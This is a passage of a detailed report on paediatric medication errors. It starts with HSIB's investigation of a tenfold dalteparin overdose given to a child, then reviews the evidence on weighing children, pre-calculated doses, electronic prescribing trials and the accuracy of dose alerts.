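The pharmacist was covering the ward for a colleague. She had lost time that morning to a distressing event outside work, and she reviewed the order from a noisy pharmacy office instead of on the ward. She had not heard about the new plan and was expecting a different drug. She thought the dose was high and looked it up in the BNFC, but she skipped her usual calculation. She saw the "15" and did not notice that the order was for 15,000 units rather than 1,500.

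She also told HSIB that she had wondered how the nurses would prepare the dose, until she realised that a 15,000-unit pre-filled syringe was available. This is hard to reconcile with her misreading the order as 1,500 units, because the syringe matches only the incorrect dose of 15,000. She may have thought that the digits looked right and the syringe was convenient, without comparing 15,000 with 1,500.

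Her approval appeared in the system as a green tick beside her name. A technician then prepared the order from a printed worksheet. These worksheets used to be pink for children and yellow for adults, but the new system printed them all on white paper, with nothing to show that the patient was a child. The syringes matched the worksheet, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The label instructed nurses to give the full contents.

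One nurse said someone from the pharmacy had also phoned the ward to say the dose was high but approved. She had not taken the call, nobody had written it down, and HSIB could not establish the details.

### Five doses and seven nurses

The table shows who gave and checked each dose, using HSIB's numbering of the nurses.

| Dose | Nurses | Doubts | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 7.08 pm | 1 and 2 | Nurse 2 questioned the large dose | The reported call from the pharmacy and the haematology note |
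| Saturday, 6.35 am | 3 and 4 | Nurse 4 said it was very high | The note, the pharmacist's approval, Nurse 3's assurances and Felicity's name on the box |
| Saturday, 10 pm | 3 and 5 | Nurse 5 called it a "whacking" dose and found it was far above the BNFC's | The note, the pharmacist's approval and experience of sick children getting unusual doses |
| Sunday, 6.18 am | 3 and 5 | None recorded | The same two nurses had given the previous dose |
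| Sunday, 5.50 pm | 6 and 7 | Nurse 6 had queried it that morning, and the BNFC showed it was out of range | Doctors, pharmacy and haematology all seemed to have approved it |

In under 47 hours, Felicity got 75,000 units instead of 7,500.

By Sunday evening, five nurses had given or checked the 15,000-unit dose, relying on the haematologist and the pharmacist. But the haematologist had agreed to a different dose, and the pharmacist had not calculated this one. Each dose given made the order seem better supported, although nobody had produced new evidence that it was right.

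The weekend ward rounds missed the error. On Saturday, a consultant unfamiliar with the electronic system discussed the dalteparin as a dose per kilogram without opening the prescription. On Sunday, a registrar did not open it either. The handwritten entry from that round could be read as "100U/kg" or "1000/kg", though HSIB elsewhere treats it as correct. The doctors were working from the agreed dose and the nurses from the prescribed one, and nobody compared the two.

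The ward had no pharmacist at weekends. The Pharmaceutical Journal headlined its article *Better pharmacist access needed to stop paediatric drug errors, concludes report*, and the ward's regular pharmacist told HSIB that an error made on a Monday would not have lasted beyond Tuesday morning. That is plausible, but a pharmacist had already approved this order on a weekday, so another review would have helped only if someone had recalculated the dose.

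HSIB's human factors adviser, a specialist in how working conditions affect people's performance, counted seven checks before the error was discovered and concluded that they were not independent. Seven independent checks that each caught half of such errors would let only 1 in 128 through, but half would get through if everyone after the first person accepted that person's conclusion.

The hospital's policy required the second nurse to verify the prescription and do the calculation separately, but the ward was often too short of staff for this. When only two registered nurses were on duty, they couldn't both leave the patients to go to the medicines room, so one prepared the drug alone and the other looked at it afterwards. Staff also told HSIB that nurses often did not look up a dose if the child had already had it. HSIB calls a check "primed" when one nurse has told the other what to expect,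 because the second nurse is then likely to find what the first one described.

The adviser found no evidence that the nurses were afraid to speak up. They raised doubts but dropped them when a colleague offered an explanation. Sick children on this ward often got doses outside the BNFC's range, so it was easier to believe that specialists had backed a high dose than that a doctor, a pharmacist and a haematologist had all made a mistake. HSIB does not record that any of these seven nurses worked out how far above the range the dose was. A specialist's judgement is a much less convincing explanation for a dose ten times too high than for one 20% too high, though both are "out of range".

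### How a nurse found the error

At about 10 pm on Sunday, an eighth nurse was preparing dalteparin for another child when she noticed a box with Felicity's name on it and a purple banner instead of the usual orange. The box contained an adult strength that the ward did not normally stock. Soon afterwards, a doctor found blood in the fluid from Felicity's feeding tube and attributed it to irritation of the stomach lining. At around 3 am, Felicity had a large vomit containing blood.

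The nurse thought about the box and the vomit during her break and decided to investigate. She knew that the usual dose was 100 units/kg and had rarely given more than 5,000 units. She looked up the prescription, calculated the dose from the BNFC and found the overdose. A registrar told the nurses to withhold the next injection, which was due that morning.

The other nurses had handled the same packaging, but most did not realise what the unfamiliar box meant, and some took Felicity's name on it as a sign that the contents were right. The adviser thinks the eighth nurse succeeded because she became suspicious before she read the haematology note. But part of her suspicion came from signs that Felicity might already be bleeding, so the discovery was too late to count as a successful safeguard. The blood test planned for 9 am on Monday might also have exposed the overdose, but by then Felicity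 would have been due a sixth dose.

### What the overdose did to Felicity

When the junior doctor cancelled the prescription on Monday morning, the left side of Felicity's face was drooping, she could not bear weight and she had had a short seizure. An urgent scan showed a new bleed on the right side of her brain. More than 13 hours later, a registrar and a haematologist discussed giving protamine, an antidote to heparin. Staff gave it, and she had an allergic reaction. She went back to intensive care on Tuesday and left hospital on 10 June. Her family told HSIB that she could walk and speak before that hospital stay but had been unable to do either since.

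HSIB concluded that the overdose contributed to excessive thinning of Felicity's blood, which contributed to the new bleed. The timing, the size of the overdose and the action of the drug support this. So does the drooping on the left of her face, since each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body. But her earlier brain bleed had spread during ordinary heparin treatment, so she might have bled again even on the correct dose of dalteparin.

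HSIB also attributes weakness on Felicity's right side to the overdose, but this is much less convincing. Its timeline records weakness in her right limbs after the second heart procedure, before she had any dalteparin. A bleed on the right side of the brain would also normally weaken the left side of the body.

The cause of her lasting disability is even harder to establish. She could no longer walk or speak after the hospital stay, which included a cardiac arrest, an extensive stroke and an earlier brain bleed as well as the overdose. HSIB does not estimate how much each contributed. RCPCH's *Medication safety*, a guideline on ward rounds written in response to the case, says only that she "suffered neurological harm".

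### What one case can and cannot show

The case shows how several safeguards can fail together. The doctor's note made the pharmacist less suspicious, the pharmacist's approval reassured the first nurses, and the first injection reassured the nurses who gave the later ones. Another check adds little protection if the person doing it relies on the same prescription and assurances.

One case cannot show how often such errors happen. HSIB chose this one because the error reached a child and seemed to have caused serious harm. The case does not include errors that the same pharmacist and nurses caught on other days. Staff or families stopped nearly half of the tenfold errors in the Toronto reports before they reached the patient, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021).

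The case also cannot show which change would have prevented the overdose. HSIB's adviser asks whether the nurses would have taken their doubts further without the haematology note. They might have, but they could still have relied on the pharmacist's approval. HSIB called for more research on second checks and better safety evidence for prescribing software, among other things. But in April 2026, RCPCH's *Safe and effective dose management in electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems* concluded that "nothing has materially changed" for frontline prescribers and their patients.

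## Preventing the error: weighing, ready-made doses and electronic prescribing

Prevention starts with weighing the child and recording the weight in the right unit before anyone orders a drug. The dose calculator in Felicity's hospital was useless without a recorded weight. Hospitals can then spare prescribers the arithmetic by working out doses in advance or having software calculate them. Each of these steps prevents only some kinds of error.

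### Weighing in kilograms

The simplest rule is to measure and record every child's weight in kilograms only. The US Emergency Nurses Association recommends this for emergency departments, and the American Academy of Pediatrics supports the recommendation. Yet *Weight-Based Dosing in Children* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2017) cites an assessment that found half of US hospitals did not do this.

Scales that display only kilograms should prevent most mix-ups with pounds, but not typing errors. In one of the Pennsylvania reports collected by Bailey and colleagues, a child weighing 5.6 kg was recorded as 67 kg, and the anaesthetist ordered 67 micrograms of the opioid fentanyl instead of 5.6. The pharmacy stopped the order in the recovery room, but the child had already received an unrecorded dose in the operating theatre and had trouble breathing.

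Scales can also be wrong, and reweighing a patient on the same scale won't reveal a consistent error. In another report, a nurse weighed a patient twice in the emergency department and got 62 kg both times, but the ward's scale showed 72.2 kg. The nurse then stood on the first scale herself and found that it was off by 10 kg and needed a new battery.

According to Patient Safety Solutions, good software prompts users for the unit when they enter a weight, and for a new weight after two or three weeks. The weight also has to reach every system that uses it. In one hospital, corrections in the main record did not carry over to the pharmacy's software, so pharmacists could keep calculating doses from the old weight.

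Wrong weights seldom cause injury. Eleven of the 1,291 Pennsylvania reports described harm, and only one of the patients harmed was a child. Hagedorn, Kirkendall and Kouril searched electronic records for wrong weights and found that dosing errors were rare and most likely in urgent care (*Assessing frequency and risk of weight entry errors in pediatrics*, 2017).

### Estimating weight in an emergency

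Staff cannot always weigh a child who is having a seizure or a cardiac arrest. In *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Paediatric Life Support*, Djakow, Turner and colleagues (2025) recommend first asking the parents for the child's weight. If the parents don't know it, the guidelines prefer estimating it from the child's length and build over using a formula.

A common benchmark for weight-estimation methods, given in the 2023 review *Weight Estimation for Drug Dose Calculations in the Prehospital Setting*, is that 70% of estimates should fall within 10% of the true weight and 95% within 20%. Even an estimate that is 10% out uses up the whole margin that the Canadian intensive care panel allowed for most drugs.

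The best-known tool is the Broselow tape, which staff lay beside the child to read off a weight and a colour zone with matching doses. It estimates weight from length alone and seldom meets the benchmark. *The accuracy of emergency weight estimation systems in children* (Wells, Goldstein and Bentley, 2017) reviewed 98 studies of the tape and its alternatives. In one of them, the tape's estimate was within 10% of actual weight for just under 60% of 3,869 Thai children. The tape tends to underestimate the weight of older and heavier children and overestimate that of thin ones. In South Sudan, it put some severely malnourished children two colour zones too high. Many older children are also too tall for it.

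Newer tools add a measure of build. With the PAWPER XL tape, staff measure length and then score the child's build from 1 (very thin) to 7 (extremely obese), as *Validation of the Pediatric Advanced Weight Prediction in the Emergency Room* describes. The Mercy method uses the length and circumference of the upper arm. Both generally meet the benchmark, though their accuracy depends on how carefully staff use them. The original PAWPER tape did less well in a US study of 1,698 children, where nurses gave many of them the wrong build score.

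Age formulas are the easiest way of estimating a child's weight and usually the least accurate of the formal methods. For example, the formula weight = 2.5 × age in years + 7.5 gives 17.5 kg for every 4-year-old. In a Zambian study, the Broselow tape was more accurate than all 14 formulas tested, but it was still not accurate. Guesses by doctors and nurses are generally poor.

Parents' estimates of their child's weight were the most accurate in several studies, but not in all. In a Thai study, about a fifth of parents could not give an estimate. Among American families phoning for an ambulance, more than 20% of estimates were wrong by over 20%, which fails the accuracy benchmark. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Application for Pediatric Weight Estimation* reports that a phone camera with AI was about as accurate as the Broselow tape in 1,335 children, but the tape itself is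 not very accurate.

In children with obesity, underestimating weight may matter less than one would expect from these figures. Djakow and colleagues advise using ideal weight for most resuscitation drugs, including adrenaline, because those drugs do not spread into excess fat. A tape that underestimates the weight of a child with obesity may therefore lead to a better dose of these drugs than scales. Overestimating a malnourished child's weight has no similar benefit.

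### Errors in simulated resuscitations

A reasonable weight does not guarantee a correct dose. In one American study reviewed by Wells and colleagues, staff used the Broselow tape but gave only 56% of doses correctly.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues filmed 15 teams at an English teaching hospital to see where medication errors arise. Each team of two doctors and two nurses treated a mannequin representing either an 8 kg baby with a prolonged seizure or a 9 kg baby with suspected meningococcal sepsis. The teams had their usual reference books, charts and pumps. Of 180 drug administrations, 52 (29%) contained an error, and every team made at least one. Five specialists rated 30 of the errors as minor, 16 as moderate and six as severe. Staff noticed only two of the 52, so incident reports would have missed nearly all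 of them.

Eight errors began with the prescription and 40 with preparing or giving the drug. In 20 cases, the diluent or the concentration was wrong. So better prescribing alone would have prevented only a small share of these errors.

A calculator would not have prevented the two worst errors. The worst involved thiopentone, an anaesthetic. The doctors asked for two 32 mg doses to be prepared, but a nurse read the line above on the chart, which was for 160 mg of phenytoin, and the team gave 160 mg of thiopentone twice. The "baby" got 320 mg instead of 32 mg. This tenfold overdose came from a fivefold misreading and a second injection, not a misplaced decimal point. In the next worst case, a doctor looked up calcium chloride under the wrong condition and ordered 8.8 mmol instead of 0.99 mmol.

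Other simulations found different error rates, partly because the researchers looked at different steps. Porter, Barcega and Kim (2014) found an error rate of 26.5% in trainees' prescribing across 49 simulated resuscitations. Enriquez and Gómez Traverso (2017) found 12 errors in 120 doses prescribed during emergency training sessions in Argentina. Appelbaum and colleagues traced only 4% of administrations to a prescribing error, but they also filmed the steps after prescribing.

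Tests on mannequins cannot measure how often such errors injure children, and the English teams knew what the study was about, which may have made them more careful. But similar problems occur in real orders. Boggs, in *Emergency-medicine Residents Often Miscalculate IV Doses for Kids*, reports a review of 500 consecutive orders for intravenous drugs in a New York children's emergency department. One in five orders differed from the recommended dose by more than 10%.

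### Doses worked out in advance

With a pre-calculated dose table, someone does the arithmetic before the emergency, and a colleague has time to check it. Larose and colleagues (2017) tested this approach in *Decreasing Prescribing Errors During Pediatric Emergencies*, a randomised simulation trial. Residents in a children's emergency department used either a handbook with pre-calculated doses for each weight or a card listing doses in mg/kg. The researchers planned for 40 residents to work through four cases each, according to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah.

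Patient Safety Solutions reports that the handbook did not lower the overall rate of prescribing errors but was strongly associated with fewer tenfold errors, both in single injections and in continuous infusions. This is probably because a doctor with the handbook can still choose the wrong drug or leave something out, but no longer does the multiplication in which it is easy to misplace a decimal point. Counting only total errors would have missed the difference in tenfold errors.

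Dosing tables can also lead to errors. Staff who have the wrong weight for a child will turn to the wrong page, and a misprint affects every child of that weight until someone notices it.

Dose bands simplify the table further by giving one dose to all children within a range of weights, so some doses are too high or too low. To keep every dose within 10% of the correct one, the heaviest child in a band can weigh at most 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.22 times as much as the lightest. A band from 10 to 12.2 kg, with doses calculated for 11 kg, just meets that limit, and 12 such bands would cover every weight from 5 to 50 kg. A child placed one band too high would get a dose 10% to 34% too large, which is too much for a drug such as heparin.

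Standard concentrations do a similar job for infusions. The hospital stocks each drug in one or two fixed strengths, so nurses do not have to mix a different solution for every child. They still need the pump rate:

rate in mL an hour = micrograms/kg a minute × weight × 60 ÷ concentration

A 10 kg child receiving 0.1 micrograms/kg/minute needs 3 mL/hour of a 20 micrograms/mL solution. A table or the pump can provide this rate. Ready-mixed solutions would also address the dilution errors that were common in the English simulations.

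Apps can work out the dose for any weight and show the nurse how to prepare it. In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, a 2017 simulation trial, nurses prepared 20 infusions with an app and got them all right. They got 14 of 20 wrong by their usual methods, and one overdose was more than 50 times the intended amount. The advantage was smaller in *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, a 2026 trial at several centres, where 21.2% of preparations with an app contained an error, against 45.7% without it. The app also delayed adrenaline by about 10 seconds. The 2021 trial *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors* still showed a benefit when the researchers counted only deviations of 50% or more, so the app prevented large errors as well as small ones. But the participants had learned to use it just minutes earlier, and in practice months might pass between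 training and an emergency.

In *Using a preprinted order sheet to reduce prescription errors*, a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, orders on a structured paper form were about half as likely to contain an error as orders on a blank one.

Total error counts can exaggerate how much such tools reduce dosing errors. In *Analysis of the efficacy of an experimental expert system of medical prescription*, 20 doctors prescribed ten drugs for an imaginary child, first by hand and then with a program. Errors fell from 57 to one, but only six of the 57 were wrong doses, while 23 were omissions.

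### The Sydney trial

Full electronic prescribing systems combine dose calculators, ready-made orders and warnings. Early evaluations in children had very mixed results, and many barely described the software. In *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015) found one evaluation that did not describe the software at all.

*Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of such a system on general children's wards, at a 310-bed hospital in Sydney. The hospital had already decided to put the system on every ward, so the researchers could not keep some wards on paper throughout. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the wards start on paper and switch one after another in random order. For most of the trial, some wards are on paper while others use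 the software, so researchers can separate its effect from hospital-wide changes. Nine wards, in eight groups, switched at weekly intervals over 11 weeks in 2016. The cancer and intensive care wards did not take part.

Three pharmacists from outside the hospital reviewed 35,260 orders for 4,821 patients. Of these, 9,635 were on paper, 16,734 came from the first 70 days of electronic prescribing, and 8,891 came from a sample taken a year later. The pharmacists rated each clinical error, such as a wrong dose or route, on a five-point scale of potential harm. Any error that could have caused at least temporary harm needing treatment counted as a potential adverse drug event.

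The table gives errors per 100 orders. The ratios in brackets compare each period with paper, followed by their 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Paper | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical errors | 14.5 | 17.6 (1.05; 0.92 to 1.21) | 11.7 (0.64; 0.56 to 0.72) |
| Potential adverse drug events | 3.7 | 4.9 (1.62; 1.28 to 2.04) | 3.4 (0.93; 0.72 to 1.19) |
| Wrong doses | 6.7 | 7.7 (1.22; 1.04 to 1.43) | 6.0 (0.79; 0.68 to 0.93) |
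| Duplicated drugs | 1.5 | 2.7 (1.82; 1.26 to 2.63) | 2.3 (1.48; 1.05 to 2.09) |
| Errors per 100 orders for high-risk medicines | 19.3 | 17.2 (0.88; 0.66 to 1.16) | 13.2 (0.67; 0.51 to 0.88) |

The ratios do not match the raw rates because the researchers adjusted for the children's ages and for differences between wards and patients. For the first 70 days, they also adjusted for trends over time. These adjustments sometimes made a large difference. After a year, the raw rate of all errors had fallen by 19%, while the adjusted rate had fallen by 36%.

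The researchers planned the trial expecting errors to fall by 60%. Over the first 70 days, the total number of errors did not clearly change, and potential adverse drug events rose by 62%. The researchers separately counted procedural faults in how doctors wrote orders, and the software immediately reduced these by 35%.

In 122 short interviews, doctors and nurses said they were inexperienced with the system and had trouble using paper and screens together. Training had been compulsory, and junior doctors had to pass exercises before they could log in, but they trained in a classroom, without the interruptions of a ward. Two earlier studies had also found no improvement six and nine months after a switch, and one found fewer errors at about 15 months. Hospitals that evaluate a system after six months may therefore be judging it too early.

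After a year, errors had fallen by 36%, but potential adverse drug events had returned to roughly their level under paper prescribing. The interval for that change, 0.72 to 1.19, is consistent with anything from a 28% fall to a 19% rise. Wrong routes and wrong frequencies fell most, by 56% and 53%. Wrong doses, the most common error throughout, fell by 21%.

The one-year result is also weaker evidence than the 70-day result because no ward was still using paper by then, which left only a before-and-after comparison. The hospital made no other major changes to medication safety in that time, but the researchers could not rule out other causes.

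A panel of clinicians reviewed 368 potentially harmful errors in 172 patients from the paper period and the first 70 days, and found evidence of actual harm in 21. The harm was minor in eight patients, moderate in 12 and serious in one. The panel judged error to be the certain cause in only four cases, the probable cause in eight and a possible cause in nine. Dose errors contributed to the harm in 15 of the 21 (71%), so they deserve more attention than their share of all errors alone would warrant.

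The rate of harmful errors was 1.45 per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 with the software. This is weak evidence either way, because a trial would need at least 32,000 orders in each group to detect a halving of that rate. The true rates were probably higher, since staff had noticed fewer than one in five of the errors and were unlikely to test for or record the effects of an overdose they hadn't noticed. The panel's work took from 2019 to 2021, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it for the one-year sample, so it is not known whether harm fell along with the errors.

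### Errors that software creates

Some of the new errors come from the software. For *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) went back to the Sydney hospital's records and added a sample from 2020, four years after the switch. They examined 1,315 potentially harmful errors and tried to reproduce them in a test copy of the system. The design of the software or the way doctors had to use it had probably contributed to 428 of the errors, about a third.

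These technology-related errors made up a larger share of the more dangerous errors: 27% of those with moderate potential for harm, 62% of those with major potential and 17 of the 21 that could have killed a child.

The most common cause was a change in how doctors worked. A paper chart shows the current drugs on the page where the doctor writes the next one. On the screen, an order set (a ready-made group of orders) could partly hide the current list, so doctors prescribed drugs the child was already getting. Two doctors with the same record open could also miss each other's changes unless they refreshed the page. Some doctors corrected an order by typing a new one and forgot to stop the old one. These duplicate orders were the most common result of technology-related errors, and the opioid oxycodone was the drug most often involved.

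Doctors also picked the wrong line from a menu, or chose a ready-made order and changed only part of it. One doctor changed an order for the anti-sickness drug ondansetron from intravenous to oral but left in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes. The adult default in Felicity's case was dangerous in the same way.

These errors persisted despite experience with the system. They fell from 1.47 per 100 orders in the first 70 days to 0.87 after a year, then rose to 1.11 after four years, which was not clearly different from the starting rate. Raban and colleagues point out that new junior doctors arrive every year and that managers may not recognise which errors come from the software.

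Technology-related errors grew to 43% of the total after four years partly because other errors had become rarer. The raw rate of all potentially harmful errors fell from 3.7 per 100 orders on paper in 2016 to 2.6 in 2020. Raban and colleagues did not test that difference, and much else may have changed in four years, including the patients during the pandemic. But the lower rate suggests that a benefit could take longer than a year to appear.

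In 2021, pharmacists entered all 428 orders into the test system to see how it would respond. Its safeguards could have prevented 140 of them, or about a third, if doctors had used the safeguards as intended. In 99 cases, the safeguard was a well-designed ready-made order or a visual cue. Alerts accounted for 31 and blocks for only ten. One block stopped doctors from leaving a dose in mg/kg instead of converting it to a total dose. More alerts would not solve every problem, since an alert for duplicate drugs cannot detect a drug that is still on a paper chart.

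### Deaths after electronic ordering

Two American children's hospitals compared deaths before and after they introduced electronic ordering. Deaths rose at one and fell at the other. Both used software from Cerner, which also supplied the Sydney hospital.

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to electronic prescribing over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children who came from other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). The odds of death were 2.4 times as high after the switch, or 3.28 times as high after adjusting for other predictors of death (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

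Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford switched to electronic prescribing in November 2007. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) compared 80,063 discharges over nearly seven years before the switch with 17,432 in the 18 months after it. Deaths fell from 1.008 to 0.716 per 100 discharges, a drop of 29% before adjustment and 20% after it (confidence interval 0.8% to 40%). The team's estimate of 36 fewer deaths fits the adjusted figure, since 20% of the earlier rate over 17,432 discharges is about 35.

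Neither study had a comparison group that kept using paper orders, so other changes could have affected both results. Pittsburgh's five months ran through the winter, but the rise remained when the researchers compared the same months of the year, according to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006). Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* notes that deaths at Stanford had already fallen after the hospital set up rapid response teams in 2005.

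Han and colleagues studied only transferred children, many of whom needed treatment within minutes, and only during the first few months. Longhurst and colleagues averaged over nearly all inpatients and a much longer period, so a brief rise in deaths among the sickest children would have been harder to see.

The preparations also differed. In Pittsburgh, doctors could no longer enter orders before a transferred child arrived and had no working order sets. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that ordering for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. Nurses could no longer take urgent drugs from the ward's cabinet until the order had gone through the system. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, blamed such changes in working practice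 rather than the software alone.

Stanford's team knew about Pittsburgh's results and spent 18 months planning. They ran the system alongside paper before the switch and built 300 order sets, Longhurst told Today's Hospitalist in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010). They could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough, so they kept those babies' orders on paper for six months. Stanford also switched the whole hospital at once, so the speed of Pittsburgh's switch cannot fully explain its results.

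Two other before-and-after studies, both in children's intensive care, found no significant change in deaths. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* reports that deaths fell from 4.2% to 3.46% in one study, and that the adjusted odds ratio in the other was 0.71, with an interval of 0.32 to 1.57. That interval is consistent with either a large benefit or a substantial harm.

These studies provide little evidence on whether electronic prescribing prevents deaths from wrong doses. Longhurst said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that harm from drugs, already rare at Stanford, had not changed significantly. He thought faster delivery of urgent drugs, scans and test results was a more likely reason for the fall in deaths. In Pittsburgh, an earlier study of the same system had found a significant improvement in adverse drug events, so the hospital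 may have made drug treatment safer for most children while delaying it for those who needed it most urgently.

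## Automated dose alerts: setting the limits and measuring what they catch

Dose-range alerts, the warnings that Felicity's hospital had not set up for dalteparin, can be soft stops or hard stops. The doctor can dismiss a soft stop and continue, but a hard stop blocks the order until the doctor changes it or gets special authorisation. Alerts can catch both typing and arithmetic mistakes, but they depend on accurate limits, an accurate weight and a doctor who reads them.

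### How the software selects the limits

Ferranti and colleagues report that Duke's system, before checking a dose, first determines whether the patient counts as a child, meaning under 14, or under 18 and weighing less than 45 kg. It then looks for a stored rule that matches the drug and up to six facts about the patient: age since birth, age since conception, dosing weight, ward, illness and whether the kidneys are impaired. It takes what it can from the hospital's records and prompts the doctor for the rest.

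The software suggests a dose only if exactly one rule fits. Otherwise, the doctor types a dose without a suggestion, much as on a paper order. Doctors at Duke soon got used to the suggestions and were concerned when none appeared. Many expected the computer to prevent any bad decision, although the hospital had never meant it to.

Dose limits can also depend on the route. For severe infections, *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, a table from the University of California, San Francisco, caps a single dose of the antibiotic Septra at 320 mg by mouth or feeding tube and 480 mg into a vein. Both figures count only trimethoprim, one of Septra's two ingredients.

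Once the software has a rule, it compares several figures. The commercial rules that Kirkendall (2012), in *Pediatric Drug-Dosing Rules*, examined contain a minimum and maximum single dose, a total daily dose, and a minimum and maximum number of doses a day. With an adult maximum added, an order passes the overdose check if all three of these are true:

single dose ÷ weight ≤ single-dose limit per kg

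single dose × doses per day ÷ weight ≤ daily limit per kg

single dose ≤ adult maximum

For the 25 kg child on paracetamol, the limits are 15 mg/kg a dose, 60 mg/kg a day and 1,000 mg for any single dose. An order for 375 mg four times a day passes. Software that checks only single doses would also pass an order for 375 mg every two hours, even though it adds up to 4,500 mg a day, or 180 mg/kg, which is three times the daily limit.

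### How a wrong weight gets past the alert

If a child's record has no weight, Duke's software prompts for one before the doctor can order any drug. Other systems have issued dose alerts without a usable weight. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) list a weight missing from the electronic record among the reasons doctors gave for overriding dose alerts.

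A wrong weight is more dangerous than a missing one, because the dose calculator multiplies by the recorded weight and the alert divides by it. The weight cancels out:

calculated dose = dose per kg × recorded weight

dose per kg that the alert checks = calculated dose ÷ recorded weight = dose per kg

The per-kilogram check will therefore pass an unrounded dose from the calculator, however wrong the recorded weight is, as long as the dose per kilogram is acceptable. The toddler in Bokser's case weighed 11.3 kg but was recorded as 25 kg. An alert using the recorded weight would have calculated her 225 mg of clindamycin as 9 mg/kg, close to the 10 mg/kg of the corrected dose, when she was getting 19.9 mg/kg. If a doctor had ordered the correct 113 mg against the wrong weight, the software would have calculated 4.5 mg/kg and might have warned of an underdose.

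The adult maximum is the only dose limit that doesn't depend on the recorded weight, and it is too high to protect a toddler. The software therefore also needs to check the weight itself. Duke's system compares each weight with growth curves and warns if it is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. It also warns if the weight differs from the previous one by about 10% or more, though each ward can set its own threshold. When someone updates a weight, the system reminds the doctor to adjust doses based on the old one.

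Bokser recommends running such checks as the weight is typed in, when the nurse can still look at the child or the scales. State of Oregon's *EPIC Weight Alert* shows an example from Epic, a widely used records system. The screen displayed "Is this the right weight?" after someone entered 5.2 kg for a 14-month-old girl whose projected weight was 10 kg.

Weight checks also produce false alarms. By definition, about 6% of the children used to draw a growth curve fall outside the 3rd and 97th percentiles, and Duke treats many children with poor growth or obesity. A hospital cannot compare a child's weight with an earlier one if it has never weighed the child before, as may happen in an emergency department.

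### Why most alerts are false alarms

Three measures describe how well an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of wrong doses that trigger it, and specificity is the share of correct doses that do not. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a wrong dose. Doctors experience this measure most directly, because it determines how often an alert is worth reading.

The predictive value follows from the other two measures and the error rate. If doctors write N orders and a fraction p of them contain a wrong dose, then:

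true alerts = N × p × sensitivity

false alerts = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The predictive value is the number of true alerts divided by all alerts. N appears in every term and cancels out:

predictive value = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, 0.5% of which contain a wrong dose, and the alert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%.

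| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct dose | 398 | 9,552 | 9,950 |
| Total | 443 | 9,557 | 10,000 |

The alert flags nine out of ten errors and 4% of correct orders. Because correct orders outnumber wrong ones by 199 to one, only 45 of its 443 warnings (10%) identify real errors.

Greater sensitivity would barely improve the alert's predictive value, which would rise only to 11% even if the alert caught all 50 errors. Halving the false alarms would raise the predictive value to 18%. Specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for half of the warnings to be right.

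### What the alerts caught in one children's hospital

Few studies have measured alert accuracy. The review *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* found 17 eligible studies, published between 1998 and 2015, of which only eight covered dosing.

*Sensitivity and specificity of dosing alerts for dosing errors* (Stultz, Porter and Nahata, 2014) examined 47,181 orders that doctors wrote for children in hospital in July 2011. It identified 257 dosing errors, or 0.54% of the orders. Of these errors, 60.3% triggered an alert (the sensitivity), while 96.2% of the orders without an error triggered no alert (the specificity). Of the alerts, 8.0% pointed to a real error. These percentages imply about 155 errors with an alert, 102 without one and nearly 1,800 false alarms.

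The hospital had adapted the vendor's rules to its own practice. With the original rules, the sensitivity would have been 54.1%, so the adapted rules caught about 16 more errors that month. The system most often missed errors because it had no separate dose ranges for different illnesses. Duke's ampicillin rules give 100 mg/kg for some babies with meningitis and 50 mg/kg for small children having a liver transplant, so a single limit high enough for meningitis would let through a doubled dose for a transplant patient.

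Doctors overrode the alerts for all of the roughly 155 errors that triggered one. About 63 of those wrong doses (40.6%) reached the child. Someone, probably a pharmacist in many cases, stopped the other 92 or so, and Stultz and colleagues think the alerts may have helped. The study may also understate the alerts' benefit if doctors corrected some orders after seeing a warning and those orders never entered the error count.

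The predictive value of 8% would not apply to a hospital with a different error rate, and 0.54% is unusually low. With the 6.7% rate of wrong doses on paper in the Sydney trial, and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of the alerts would be right. Reviewers who count smaller deviations as errors raise the measured error rate, which can make the same alerts look much more accurate.

An alert can also correctly flag a dosing error without being useful. *On the alert*, a paper from a European workshop, defines sensitivity by whether an alert appears when a patient is at risk of harm from a drug. By that definition, a warning about an ampicillin dose that is 12% too high but harmless is a false alarm.

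### Errors in the rules

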